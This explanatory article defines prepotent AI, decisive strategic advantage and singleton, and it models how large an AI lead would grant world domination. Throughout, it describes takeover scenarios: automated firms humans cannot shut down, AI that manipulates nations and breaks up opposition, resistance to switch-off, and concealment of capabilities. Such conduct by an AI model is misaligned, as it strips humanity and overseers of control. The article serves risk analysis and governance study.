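# Prepotent AI, Decisive Strategic Advantage and Singleton: What the Terms Mean and What Each Implies for Governance

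## What do the three terms mean, and where did they come from?

Prepotent AI, decisive strategic advantage and singleton are terms from the literature on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and each concerns AI that might come to dominate the world. A prepotent AI is a technology that would transform the Earth and that humanity could not stop once someone had deployed it. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals large enough to let its holder, whether a state, a company or an AI system, take over the world. A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions.

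The three terms apply to different kinds of thing. Prepotence is a property of a technology, measured against all of humanity, including the technology's builders. A decisive strategic advantage belongs to an actor and is measured only against that actor's competitors. The actor's AI may well do exactly what the actor wants. "Singleton" describes how power is arranged in the world as a whole, regardless of who holds it, how they got it or whether they use it well.

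### Background concepts

Discussions of all three terms rely on an older term, superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, defined a superintelligence in an FAQ posted in August 1998 as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. It could run on one computer, a network of computers or a human brain with extra circuitry. The definition covers only ability, so it does not specify how much power such an intellect would have.

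Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater. Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that AI that disempowered all humans would certainly count as transformative, but the term then describes the outcome a forecaster wants to predict and doesn't help identify its cause.

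Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers disagree about what counts as a fast one. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Writers now usually call a takeoff fast if it lasts days or weeks and slow if it lasts years. A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale but slow on the newer one, so two writers who both forecast a slow takeoff may expect it to last different lengths of time.

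The disagreement about speed centers on a possible feedback loop. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next, and years of progress might fit into months or weeks. Those who expect a gradual takeoff reply that AI's effect on research will grow from slight to modest to dramatic, which would give people time to adapt. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an undated Substack essay, explains that speed affects who ends up dominant, because a fast takeoff would put the first project far ahead of the rest, while in a slow one several projects might rise together.

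The last two background terms come from international relations. A unipolar world has one dominant power, and a multipolar world has several that can check one another. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) describes a multipolar future in which treaties, or the interactions of the AI agents themselves, keep any one agent from pulling decisively ahead. In this scenario, a shift in relative power could still end the balance.

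### Singleton

In set theory a singleton is a set with only one member. Bostrom used the word differently in debates about the far future on an email list, where in September 1998 he defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and is constrained only by physics and its own standards. In November he told the list that he was "still looking for a really good definition", and added that a singleton need not have a single mind and that the idea had more to do with efficiency on a global scale. Peter McCluskey, another list member, replied that Bostrom had described a noncoercive world government. McCluskey thought the phrase sounded odd probably because it would be hard to satisfy all of Bostrom's wishes at once. Both readings of the word, as a dominant power and as a world government, are still common and are nearly as old as its use in this field.

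The idea of a singleton reached print in an appendix to Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. The argument there is mainly about evolution rather than a machine that seizes power. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so competition among them would move quickly. Bostrom uses the word "hobbyists" for minds that spend part of their resources on activities that people value but that bring no competitive return. Hobbyists would lose ground to minds that spent everything on getting ahead. A society could protect its hobbyists, for example by taxing everyone else, but a society that refused to do so would eventually outcompete it. The protection may therefore work only if the highest level of organization contains just one independent agent, an arrangement that Bostrom named a singleton.

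The standard definition comes from a short write-up of those remarks, which a philosophy journal published in 2006. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could qualify. All three would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom needed a broad concept to compare civilizations that have this ability with those that lack it.

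### Decisive strategic advantage

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage is older than the term. In the late 1940s, only the United States had atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union could catch up. In his note on singletons, Bostrom also discusses an agency that gains "a decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom). Such an agency could use its technology to stop others from catching up, and Bostrom calls a singleton a plausible outcome of such a lead.

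The exact phrase "decisive strategic advantage" dates from *Superintelligence*, where it means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) separates the question of whether one AI project will attain such an advantage from the question of whether it will use the advantage to form a singleton. These are different questions because an actor can hold the advantage and decline to use it.

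Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of the effective altruism movement, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Even great capability may not give anyone a decisive advantage. Grace imagines an AI program whose copies, taken together, far exceed everything that humans can do. If different parties across society control the copies, there may be no single actor with an advantage, and Grace notes that new technologies usually spread this way.

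### Prepotence

Prepotent AI is the newest of the terms. Critch and Krueger (2020) introduced it in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* to discuss human extinction without first assuming superintelligence, a machine that is better than people at nearly everything. They call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse. Prepotent AI is therefore a subset of transformative AI, with the added condition that it is unstoppable.

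In English, "prepotent" means very powerful or predominant. Related words in several languages descended from Latin mean something closer to "arrogant" or "despotic", which Critch and Krueger say is narrower than what they intend. Unlike a despot, a prepotent technology need not have aims or give orders. Critch and Krueger define an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or were built by the same people, so a group of competing programs could qualify. Bostrom had argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, but they say his arguments seem to depend on an AI that behaves roughly like a rational agent, and they preferred not to assume that.

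On the paper's web page, Critch describes prepotence as a weaker property than human-level AI or superintelligence, but one sufficient for a substantial risk to human existence. "Weaker" here means that a system could meet the condition with fewer abilities. The term has remained less common than the other two, but *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog essay published a few months after the paper, recommends distinguishing prepotent from superintelligent AI to help analyze the risks.

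### How writers run the terms together

Some recent papers distinguish the concepts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents them as steps in a sequence. An actor first obtains a decisive strategic advantage, then uses it to shut down every rival AI program, which makes its dominance permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe in a race for superintelligence. The danger comes from an actor if a malevolent competitor achieves a decisive advantage, and from the technology if a competitor fails to align its AI, that is, to make it act on the values its makers intended.

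Many others merge the terms "singleton" and "decisive strategic advantage". Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, reports that Bostrom defined a singleton as a single artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the full breadth of human abilities) that has a decisive strategic advantage over humans and other AIs. This confuses a world order with an actor's position and restricts both to machines. The mistake affects Carlson's proposed remedy, which is to replace the lone AGI with many, perhaps 500 in each generation, that would compete and have to reach a consensus on a blockchain (a shared ledger that is hard to tamper with) before the next generation could begin. This might well keep any one machine from getting far ahead. But under Bostrom's note, a singleton can also form through the universal spread of a self-enforcing moral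 code, so 500 AGIs that shared a system of values and together controlled all further AI development could themselves amount to a singleton.

A related error is to assume that a singleton must be a single agent. A singleton can contain any number of agents, as Bostrom had said since 1998, but no more than one of them can be independent at the highest level. *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) predicts that people will teach one generation of AI agents, which will then teach the next. It takes the presence of multiple agents as evidence against the singleton scenario and concludes that the existential risk from that scenario should not be a serious concern. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) makes a similar assumption. It attributes to Bostrom a "singleton AI", a centralized intelligence that dominates all decision-making, and objects that systems with rigid top-down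 control tend to breed challenges to that control. This objection applies to some singletons, but Bostrom's note warns against assuming that all of them would be rigid.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* also blurs the terms. The essay treats a singleton as a permanent world government and a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to create one, although for Bostrom a world government is only one of many types of singleton. It then adds its own condition that the actor must plausibly have the political will to act. A bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity might therefore give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. This condition is reasonable in an essay about which paths to domination someone might really take, but it has the awkward consequence that a state could lose its decisive advantage by electing a more cautious leader, even if its weapons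 and those of its rivals did not change.

Bostrom's own wording contributes to the confusion. His September 1998 definition describes a singleton as a power, and his later note lists a superintelligent machine among its examples. *Superintelligence* also moves from decisive strategic advantage to the singleton within one chapter, so a reader can easily mistake a possible path to a singleton for its definition.

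Confusing the terms has practical consequences because each implies a different task. If the worry is prepotence, the task is to prevent anyone, however good their intentions, from deploying a technology that nobody could stop. If the worry is a decisive strategic advantage, the task is to watch how far one actor is ahead of the others, since such a lead can be dangerous even if every AI system obeys its owner. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, so the task there is partly one of design, which means settling who would decide and within what limits. People who watch for only one of these may overlook another. Takahashi, for instance, describes an "ecosystem" of many interdependent AI agents, none with a decisive lead, that people could no more shut down than they could the internet or the power grid. A regulator concerned only with keeping any one company from gaining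 a decisive lead would have no reason to intervene.

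## What makes an AI system prepotent?

Critch and Krueger set two conditions that a technology must meet to be prepotent. One concerns how much it would change the Earth, and the other whether people could stop it. The ecosystem of AI agents that Takahashi describes, which people could not shut down, is one form that prepotent AI could take.

### The two conditions

The standard for impact is everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Critch and Krueger treat this condition as roughly equivalent to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, but taken literally, it is stricter. A technology with only as much impact as the industrial revolution would meet Karnofsky's definition but not theirs. Little in their argument depends on this difference.

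The second condition is that the AI technology is unstoppable, meaning that no group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse its impact, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. Many large harms persist because people disagree about them or because each person waits for others to act first. Assuming agreement removes these obstacles, so the condition depends only on whether people have the means to stop or reverse the impact.

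Critch applied this test to several cases in a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Electricity fails the test because Critch thinks humanity could probably give it up, though doing so would be very difficult. Climate change also fails, because people could stop it if everyone agreed to. Critch also imagines an AI door-to-door salesman that covers the world's roofs with cheap solar panels, which makes fossil fuels almost unnecessary and changes relations between states. This AI would be transformative but not prepotent, because people could stop it by not answering the door.

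People could have a good deal of influence over the nature of a prepotent technology's impact and still be unable to stop that impact. Suppose self-running factories were spreading across the continents, and people could get them to build in deserts instead of on farmland. This might save many lives, but the factories would still be prepotent because people could not stop them from spreading.

A group of competing programs can count as one system, so a prepotent system may have many owners. In the interview, Critch says the internet, or all the world's self-driving cars, can be seen as a single system with many builders. The paper's main example is an economy of autonomous corporations. People might set up the first ones to make finance or manufacturing more efficient, and others might later take over mining, oil drilling and forestry. If some of these companies together could sustain and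 expand an economy without human workers or customers, people would have nothing left to bargain with. Critch and Krueger think the machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent.

Critch tells a longer version of this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Competing firms adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back lose business. The automated firms come to trade mostly with one another, forming a "production web" that regulators can't follow. By the time people are sure that the firms are working against human survival, the firms' facilities are too "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" to shut down. Closing one company would achieve little, since its competitors would fill the gap.

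### Three capabilities that could be enough

Critch and Krueger believe that prepotent AI is probably possible in principle, because they see no reason why human evolution should have produced the greatest possible ability to control a physical environment. They name three capabilities, any one of which might make an AI technology prepotent.

The first is technological autonomy, which means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research and engineering. An AI system with this ability might build prepotent systems, or become prepotent itself by expanding its operations, much as human industry has expanded at the expense of other animals, which cannot resist. In the interview, Critch describes small factories that make more factories, invent their own materials and eventually build weapons to defend themselves.

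Replication speed is the second property that could make an AI system prepotent. An AI technology might copy itself and use up the Earth's resources too quickly for anyone to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this to a virus that destroys a large organism by taking its cells apart for material to make more viruses. The virus only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system, which it can do without being more intelligent than its host in any ordinary sense, and the host's other abilities do not protect the host.

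The third capability, social acumen, is skill at manipulating people so that nations give up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as a precedent, which they attribute in large part to one man's influential speech and writing at a time of political unrest. In the interview, Critch describes an AI that wins public office, brokers agreements among nations, and uses threats and offers to divide people again whenever they try to organize against it.

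This last case fits awkwardly with the unanimity test. The test could mean that everyone wants the AI stopped, or that everyone is already acting together to stop it. An AI protected only by its ability to keep people from acting together would be prepotent on the first reading but not on the second. Critch evidently has the first in mind, but then it is less clear why climate change fails the test, since people who all wanted to end it might still struggle to coordinate. One answer is that the AI actively breaks up each attempt to coordinate, while climate change does not.

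The three capabilities also differ in how well they support the claim that prepotence requires less than superintelligence. Replication supports it best, as the virus example shows, but Critch finds that scenario less plausible than technological autonomy and suspects it may depend on nanotechnology. Technological autonomy supports the claim less well, because a system that could outdo all the world's best researchers together would already be superintelligent in science, if not in everything else. Critch mentions in the interview that society may also come to depend on a technology too heavily to do without it. This is the least demanding route to prepotence, and it isn't a capability of the AI.

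Critch and Krueger did not start from superintelligence because an AI technology could threaten human survival without having every ability that the standard definition of superintelligence requires. They preferred to look for "minimum viable existential risks", the smallest sets of abilities that would pose such a threat. Critch adds in the interview that he doesn't want people to put off dealing with the risk until superintelligence exists. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* agrees that prepotence is potentially the more useful concept, but asks whether a superintelligence that was not prepotent would make sense. It would, at least by definition, because superintelligence is a level of ability, while prepotence depends on what happens after deployment. A superintelligent system that its operators could still switch off would not be prepotent.

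### From transformative to unsurvivable

Prepotent AI is a subset of transformative AI, and unsurvivable AI is the subset of prepotent AI that would make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. The paper mostly calls this category misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI. Critch says in the interview that "unsurvivable" is the better word, because "misaligned" involves a value judgment about where bad outcomes begin, but some early readers preferred the more familiar term. Lucas Perry, the interviewer, pointed out that if the line is drawn at extinction, some futures that are arguably worse than extinction count as aligned.

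Humanity could survive some prepotent AI. Critch imagines a technology that people could not stop but that built infrastructure for everyone's health and education, perhaps forever. Critch and Krueger also mention an in-between case, extinctive AI, where humanity could save itself at every point but never does.

Since each category contains the next, a transformative technology must come into use first, then a prepotent one, then an unsurvivable one, although a single deployment could cross all three thresholds at once. After the first threshold, people may still be able to undo the change. After the second, they cannot undo it but may be able to influence its course. After the third, they can no longer prevent their own extinction.

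Critch and Krueger use "deployment event" for the release of a prepotent AI system and also for the moment when a system already in use becomes prepotent, because the loss of control from then on may be much the same. In one of their examples, a company is running a powerful AI system that lacks a key ability, and the system gains that ability by finding and adopting an algorithm that another group publishes. A system could also become prepotent without changing, because prepotence depends on human strength as well as the machine's. Similarly, if a war destroyed much of humanity's capacity to respond, a technology that people could previously have survived might become unsurvivable.

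### The Human Fragility Argument

None of this shows that prepotent AI would be dangerous. Critch and Krueger argue for that separately, in what they call the Human Fragility Argument. It starts from the narrow range of conditions in which people can live. They need oxygen, liquid water, complex digestible food, tolerable temperature, pressure and radiation, and air and water free of many poisons. Machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Prepotent AI would by definition change the Earth on a global scale, and nobody could stop it. Accumulated changes could eventually push one of these conditions outside the range people can survive.

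Extinction may be likely even if each path to it is unlikely, because there are many paths. Suppose human survival depended on 20 conditions, each with an independent 5% chance of failing. The chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real conditions are not independent, and nobody knows the probabilities. Critch and Krueger conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a prepotent system if no effort were made to make it safe. More effort would lower the risk, but without a rigorous theory of human safety they cannot say by how much.

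Research on extinction supports part of this argument. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), by Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, describes his team's attempt to work out how AI could kill everyone. Firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But a few hundred million tons of the most potent greenhouse gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would heat the Earth until nowhere was habitable. This last result suggests that industrial activity could push conditions on Earth beyond what humans can survive.

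Other findings count against the argument. The RAND team expects people to survive a great deal. Under ordinary climate change, for instance, they could move toward the poles. This is hard to reconcile with Critch's claim in the interview that people would die if almost any chemical element became more abundant on Earth. The team also concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, whereas Critch and Krueger worry mainly about side effects. That conclusion counts less against the argument than it seems to, because the team studied deliberate attacks in a world where people could still detect the danger and respond. One of its requirements for extinction was that the AI could keep operating without humans. A self-sustaining machine economy would already meet that requirement, and by the definition of prepotence, humans could not stop its expansion.

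A more serious weakness is the step from possible systems to actual ones. Critch and Krueger write that an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. But nobody will pick an AI system arbitrarily. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum essay on similar reasoning about the goals of AI, explains the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and someone draws a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on the method used to choose it. The probability is 1/3 if the two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if the chord is drawn through a random point on a radius at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint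 is chosen at random inside the circle.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) had already objected to this kind of reasoning. It criticized the argument that AI systems are likely to scheme against people because there are more ways to be a schemer than not. One reader of the forum essay defended counting on the grounds that almost any method of sampling AI systems would make friendly ones rare, unless someone built very specific information into the method. The essayist replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet it is not hard to create a selection process that favors legs. The essayist accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the further the counting is from how developers actually train AI.

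Critch and Krueger partly anticipate this. They say that what matters is the distribution from which a prepotent technology would come, which depends on how much effort humanity puts into safety. They leave open how much would be enough, and the precedents they cite conflict. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that complex, tightly connected systems will suffer catastrophic failures by default. Other researchers have found that well-managed organizations can run hazardous systems for decades without an incident, but a prepotent technology would have to stay safe indefinitely.

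The systems that people build will be far from a random sample, because developers test their products and customers want to avoid ones that might kill them. This selection would help less if developers didn't realize that a system was or would become prepotent, since they would have designed their safety measures for a weaker system. It might also stop working once people could no longer refuse the product.

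Critch's production web suggests a better version of the argument, in which competition replaces the random draw. Firms that produce more displace firms that produce less, whichever firms they are, so competition consistently favors more production. People need farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but the machines don't, so nothing in the competition protects them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a similar decline. In region after region, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food, until most people starve even though no one meant to kill them.

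These stories replace a claim about most possible futures with one that economists and engineers can examine, though they are not evidence. The danger depends on whether anything would keep automated production within limits people can survive once they could no longer intervene. Laws or the AI systems' own training might do so. Critch is pessimistic and thinks nobody should ever make prepotent AI, though he concedes in the interview that he may be the one who is confused and that making it safe may turn out to be easy.

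### Objections to the concept

Someone who accepts the fragility argument may still doubt that prepotence is a useful idea. One objection is that nobody can test for it, because all of humanity will never suddenly agree to stop a technology, and if people tried and failed, they would learn too late that it was prepotent. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the related criticism that their case that advanced AI would kill everyone contains no theory that data could prove wrong.

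That criticism weakens predictions about prepotent AI more than it weakens the definition, since one can define prepotence without claiming that prepotent AI will exist. Researchers can also test for some of the abilities that would make a system hard to stop. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at carrying out long plans without help, concealing what it does, evading human supervision, getting into real-world systems and preventing people from switching it off. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

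Such a list is a reasonable guide to the danger from a single rogue system, but it would be a poor one for the production web, where people can't shut the companies down largely because they need what the companies provide. Critch and Krueger also warn that a system's behavior might conceal its abilities, and they call for a rigorous scientific theory of how to recognize prepotence. Until there is one, people can identify clear cases but will have to guess about systems near the threshold.

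The words "stop" and "reverse" are also unclear, mainly because the definition sets no limit on how much harm stopping or reversing the technology may cause. In one version of the production web story, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. If everyone agreed to the shutdown, there would be no human opposition, but many people might still starve. Under a literal reading, a technology that humanity could stop only by sacrificing half its members is not prepotent, although most people would probably call it unstoppable. The definition also sets no deadline, so it is unclear whether a shutdown that took 50 years would count. Critch and Krueger explicitly leave open whether an AI system "brought about" the result if it builds a second system that makes the Earth unsurvivable.

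A user of the term could fix the first two problems by stating a maximum cost and a time limit. These limits would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but they wouldn't change how the clear cases are classified. Under any sensible limits, people could stop the solar panel salesman but not self-replicating machines that overran the Earth in a week.

The last objection is that few later writers have adopted the word. Like Critch and Krueger, *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk* (2022) says that an AI need not be superintelligent to escape control, but its term is "uncontrollable", which describes an AI that can get around or counter nearly all human attempts to correct its decisions or restrict its influence. Critch's own paper with Tsimerman sorts catastrophes by who, if anyone, intended to kill, rather than by prepotence.

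Neither alternative has quite the same scope as "prepotent." The 2022 definition describes a contest between people and an AI that plans toward a goal, so it does not easily apply to a market of competing programs that has no overall goal. Critch and Tsimerman's categories apply only to futures in which almost everyone dies, which excludes an unstoppable technology that treats people well. "Prepotent" covers both cases, but because the word is rare, anyone who uses it has to explain it.

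## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and how large a lead would it take?

Unlike prepotence, a decisive strategic advantage is measured only against an actor's rivals, so the lead required depends on how strong they are. Bostrom sets the standard at complete world domination but does not specify how large a lead that would take. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, he approaches the question indirectly by asking how far the first AI project to reach superintelligence could get ahead of the second.

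### What widens or narrows the gap

Bostrom thinks much depends on the speed of takeoff, since a fast takeoff would leave the first project far ahead and a slow one would let several projects advance together. At intermediate speeds, either outcome is possible.

To judge what counts as fast, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century. The second country was roughly 49 months behind the first with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellite launches, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. All these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

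Six Cold War programs are a small sample, and all of them needed factories, test sites or launch pads. Bostrom thinks mathematical discoveries may be a closer parallel to AI. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key encryption by the early 1970s, and academics published them in 1976 and 1978. A secret lead of several years was therefore possible even in a field that needed little equipment.

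Followers can narrow a gap by copying, but Bostrom doubts that copying always gets easier as the gap grows. A project that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries because they depend on earlier advances it hasn't made, just as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. A participant in Grace's reading group asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers.

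Outsiders can also interfere with the leading project. A government might tax it, break it up under antitrust law or nationalize it, and a foreign state might steal its work or destroy it. Bostrom expects governments to do some of this if they see superintelligence coming, though he allows that they might not notice.

The leading project may get further ahead even when its takeoff overlaps with a rival's. In Bostrom's example, one project starts six months before the other. Each takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover, and Bostrom concludes that this would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

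### What a six-month lead is worth

The same lead in time can be trivial or enormous, depending on how fast capability grows. If a project's capability doubles every *d* months and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind, the leader has had *L/d* more doublings and is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the rival.

| Capability doubles every | 1-month lead | 6-month lead | 36-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
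| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2.8 times | 512 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times | about 69 billion times |

The middle row is close to a real rate of progress. One measure of AI ability, from the evaluation organization METR, is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the same tasks take people. In 2026, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that this length was doubling every 4 months, and another estimated every 4.5 months. The 69 billion in the bottom row mainly shows that no such pace could last three years.

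The formula assumes that *d* stays the same, but people who expect a decisive lead usually expect *d* to shrink. In a simple model Bostrom gives, an AI's capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, and the next doubling takes only 7.5 months. If a rival followed the same curve six months behind, the leader would be 1.3 times as capable as the rival at the crossover, 2.3 times a year later and about 8 times five months after that, even though the lead would still be six months. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, it's plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

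*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates three things that people call a lead. The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the catch-up time is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, while copying closes a fixed share *δ* of whatever gap remains, so copying helps less as the follower gets closer. Starting from a gap *G*, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

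In Gan's main case, the follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. For both figures to hold, copying has to supply about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan takes both figures as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model isn't evidence that real followers would need a year. But it does show that the time needed to close a six-month gap can vary widely. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up after the leader stopped.

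How large a lead would be decisive depends on how AI capability translates into power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over rivals who had only today's systems, but not over rivals whose AI was slightly behind. On one view it discusses, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. An AI that was 64 times as capable might design a better drone in an afternoon, but its owner would still have to build the drones.

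### Would a leader have to outproduce the world?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in a 2014 guest contribution to Grace's reading group. He argued that new technologies rarely let a small group dominate, because the rest of the world does far more research and soon overtakes it. The small group also usually does better by selling its invention than by keeping it to itself. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold productivity gain to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

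A 10,000-fold gain would make a billion-dollar team equivalent to a ten-trillion-dollar one. That would still be less than half of the world economy, and Christiano called it a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

If capability can stand in for productivity, the doubling formula converts this into a lead in time. A factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. The team would need a lead of more than 13 years if capability doubled every year, about four and a half years if it doubled every four months, and just over 13 months if it doubled every month. Four and a half years is a long lead, but it lies between Bostrom's figures for the fission bomb and for multiple-warhead missiles. Christiano's number therefore doesn't rule out a decisive lead, but it means a small project would need either very fast progress or an unusually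 long head start.

A participant posting as diegocaleiro thought the requirement too strong, because a project might need to overpower only a targeted part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It might also steal wealth faster than the world created it. Like the Italian mafia, it could run legitimate businesses, control part of the police and break up the rest.

Christiano answered that theft works only for those who are better at it than everyone else. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which requires a lot of equipment and personnel, so a very productive company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's. He did accept that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if the world suddenly came to value AI research far above other resources.

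An actor might also outgrow its rivals without seizing anything from them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that if two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them stays the same. But if AI can do all the work, an economy can turn output into more AI workers, which produce more output, and growth may keep accelerating. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), in which Y₀ is the starting size of the economy and *k* sets how much the growth rate rises with the economy's size, so a larger economy grows faster. If a leading bloc starts at 60 and the rest of the world at 40, the bloc reaches 120 when the rest reaches 60, and 600 when the rest reaches 100.

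This works only if the bloc starts with more than half of world output, since the other countries could otherwise trade with one another and outgrow it. The bloc would also have to stop them from copying its technology, which Forethought thinks would take a very large and well-coordinated effort.

A company would find this harder still. Forethought imagines one that acquires $1 trillion in machines and other physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. If that capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. But Forethought originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after the arrival of AGI, which would give the company less than one doubling in nine months. A later note on the essay says the faster pace is more plausible if AI research has sped up dramatically first.

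### Kokotajlo's case for a slow takeoff

Christiano had agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that a slow takeoff could produce one too. He granted Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw a 30% or greater chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage.

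The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo thought that Germany as it was in 1939 could have defeated the whole world of 1910, which suggests that a lead of about 30 years would have been enough to take over the world in that era. If progress were 10 times faster, a lead of three years would be enough, and if it were 100 times faster, about four months would be.

Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and Kokotajlo expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research would. The leader could also use everything its competitors published and add the discoveries it kept secret, so it would not have to discover more than everyone else combined.

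Christiano replied that the competitors would do the same with one another's private technology, by paying for it. A project that refused to sell would earn less, buy fewer computers and fall behind. Another critic thought Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910 because the industry of the time could not have supplied them. The critic added that the United States had a lead of about 30 years in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan but still failed politically. Christiano did accept that a major state might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

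Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious mistake in the argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone makes discoveries ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret discoveries to stay three years ahead. If the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, most of its acceleration comes from research that speeds up its rivals just as much, so its lead in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

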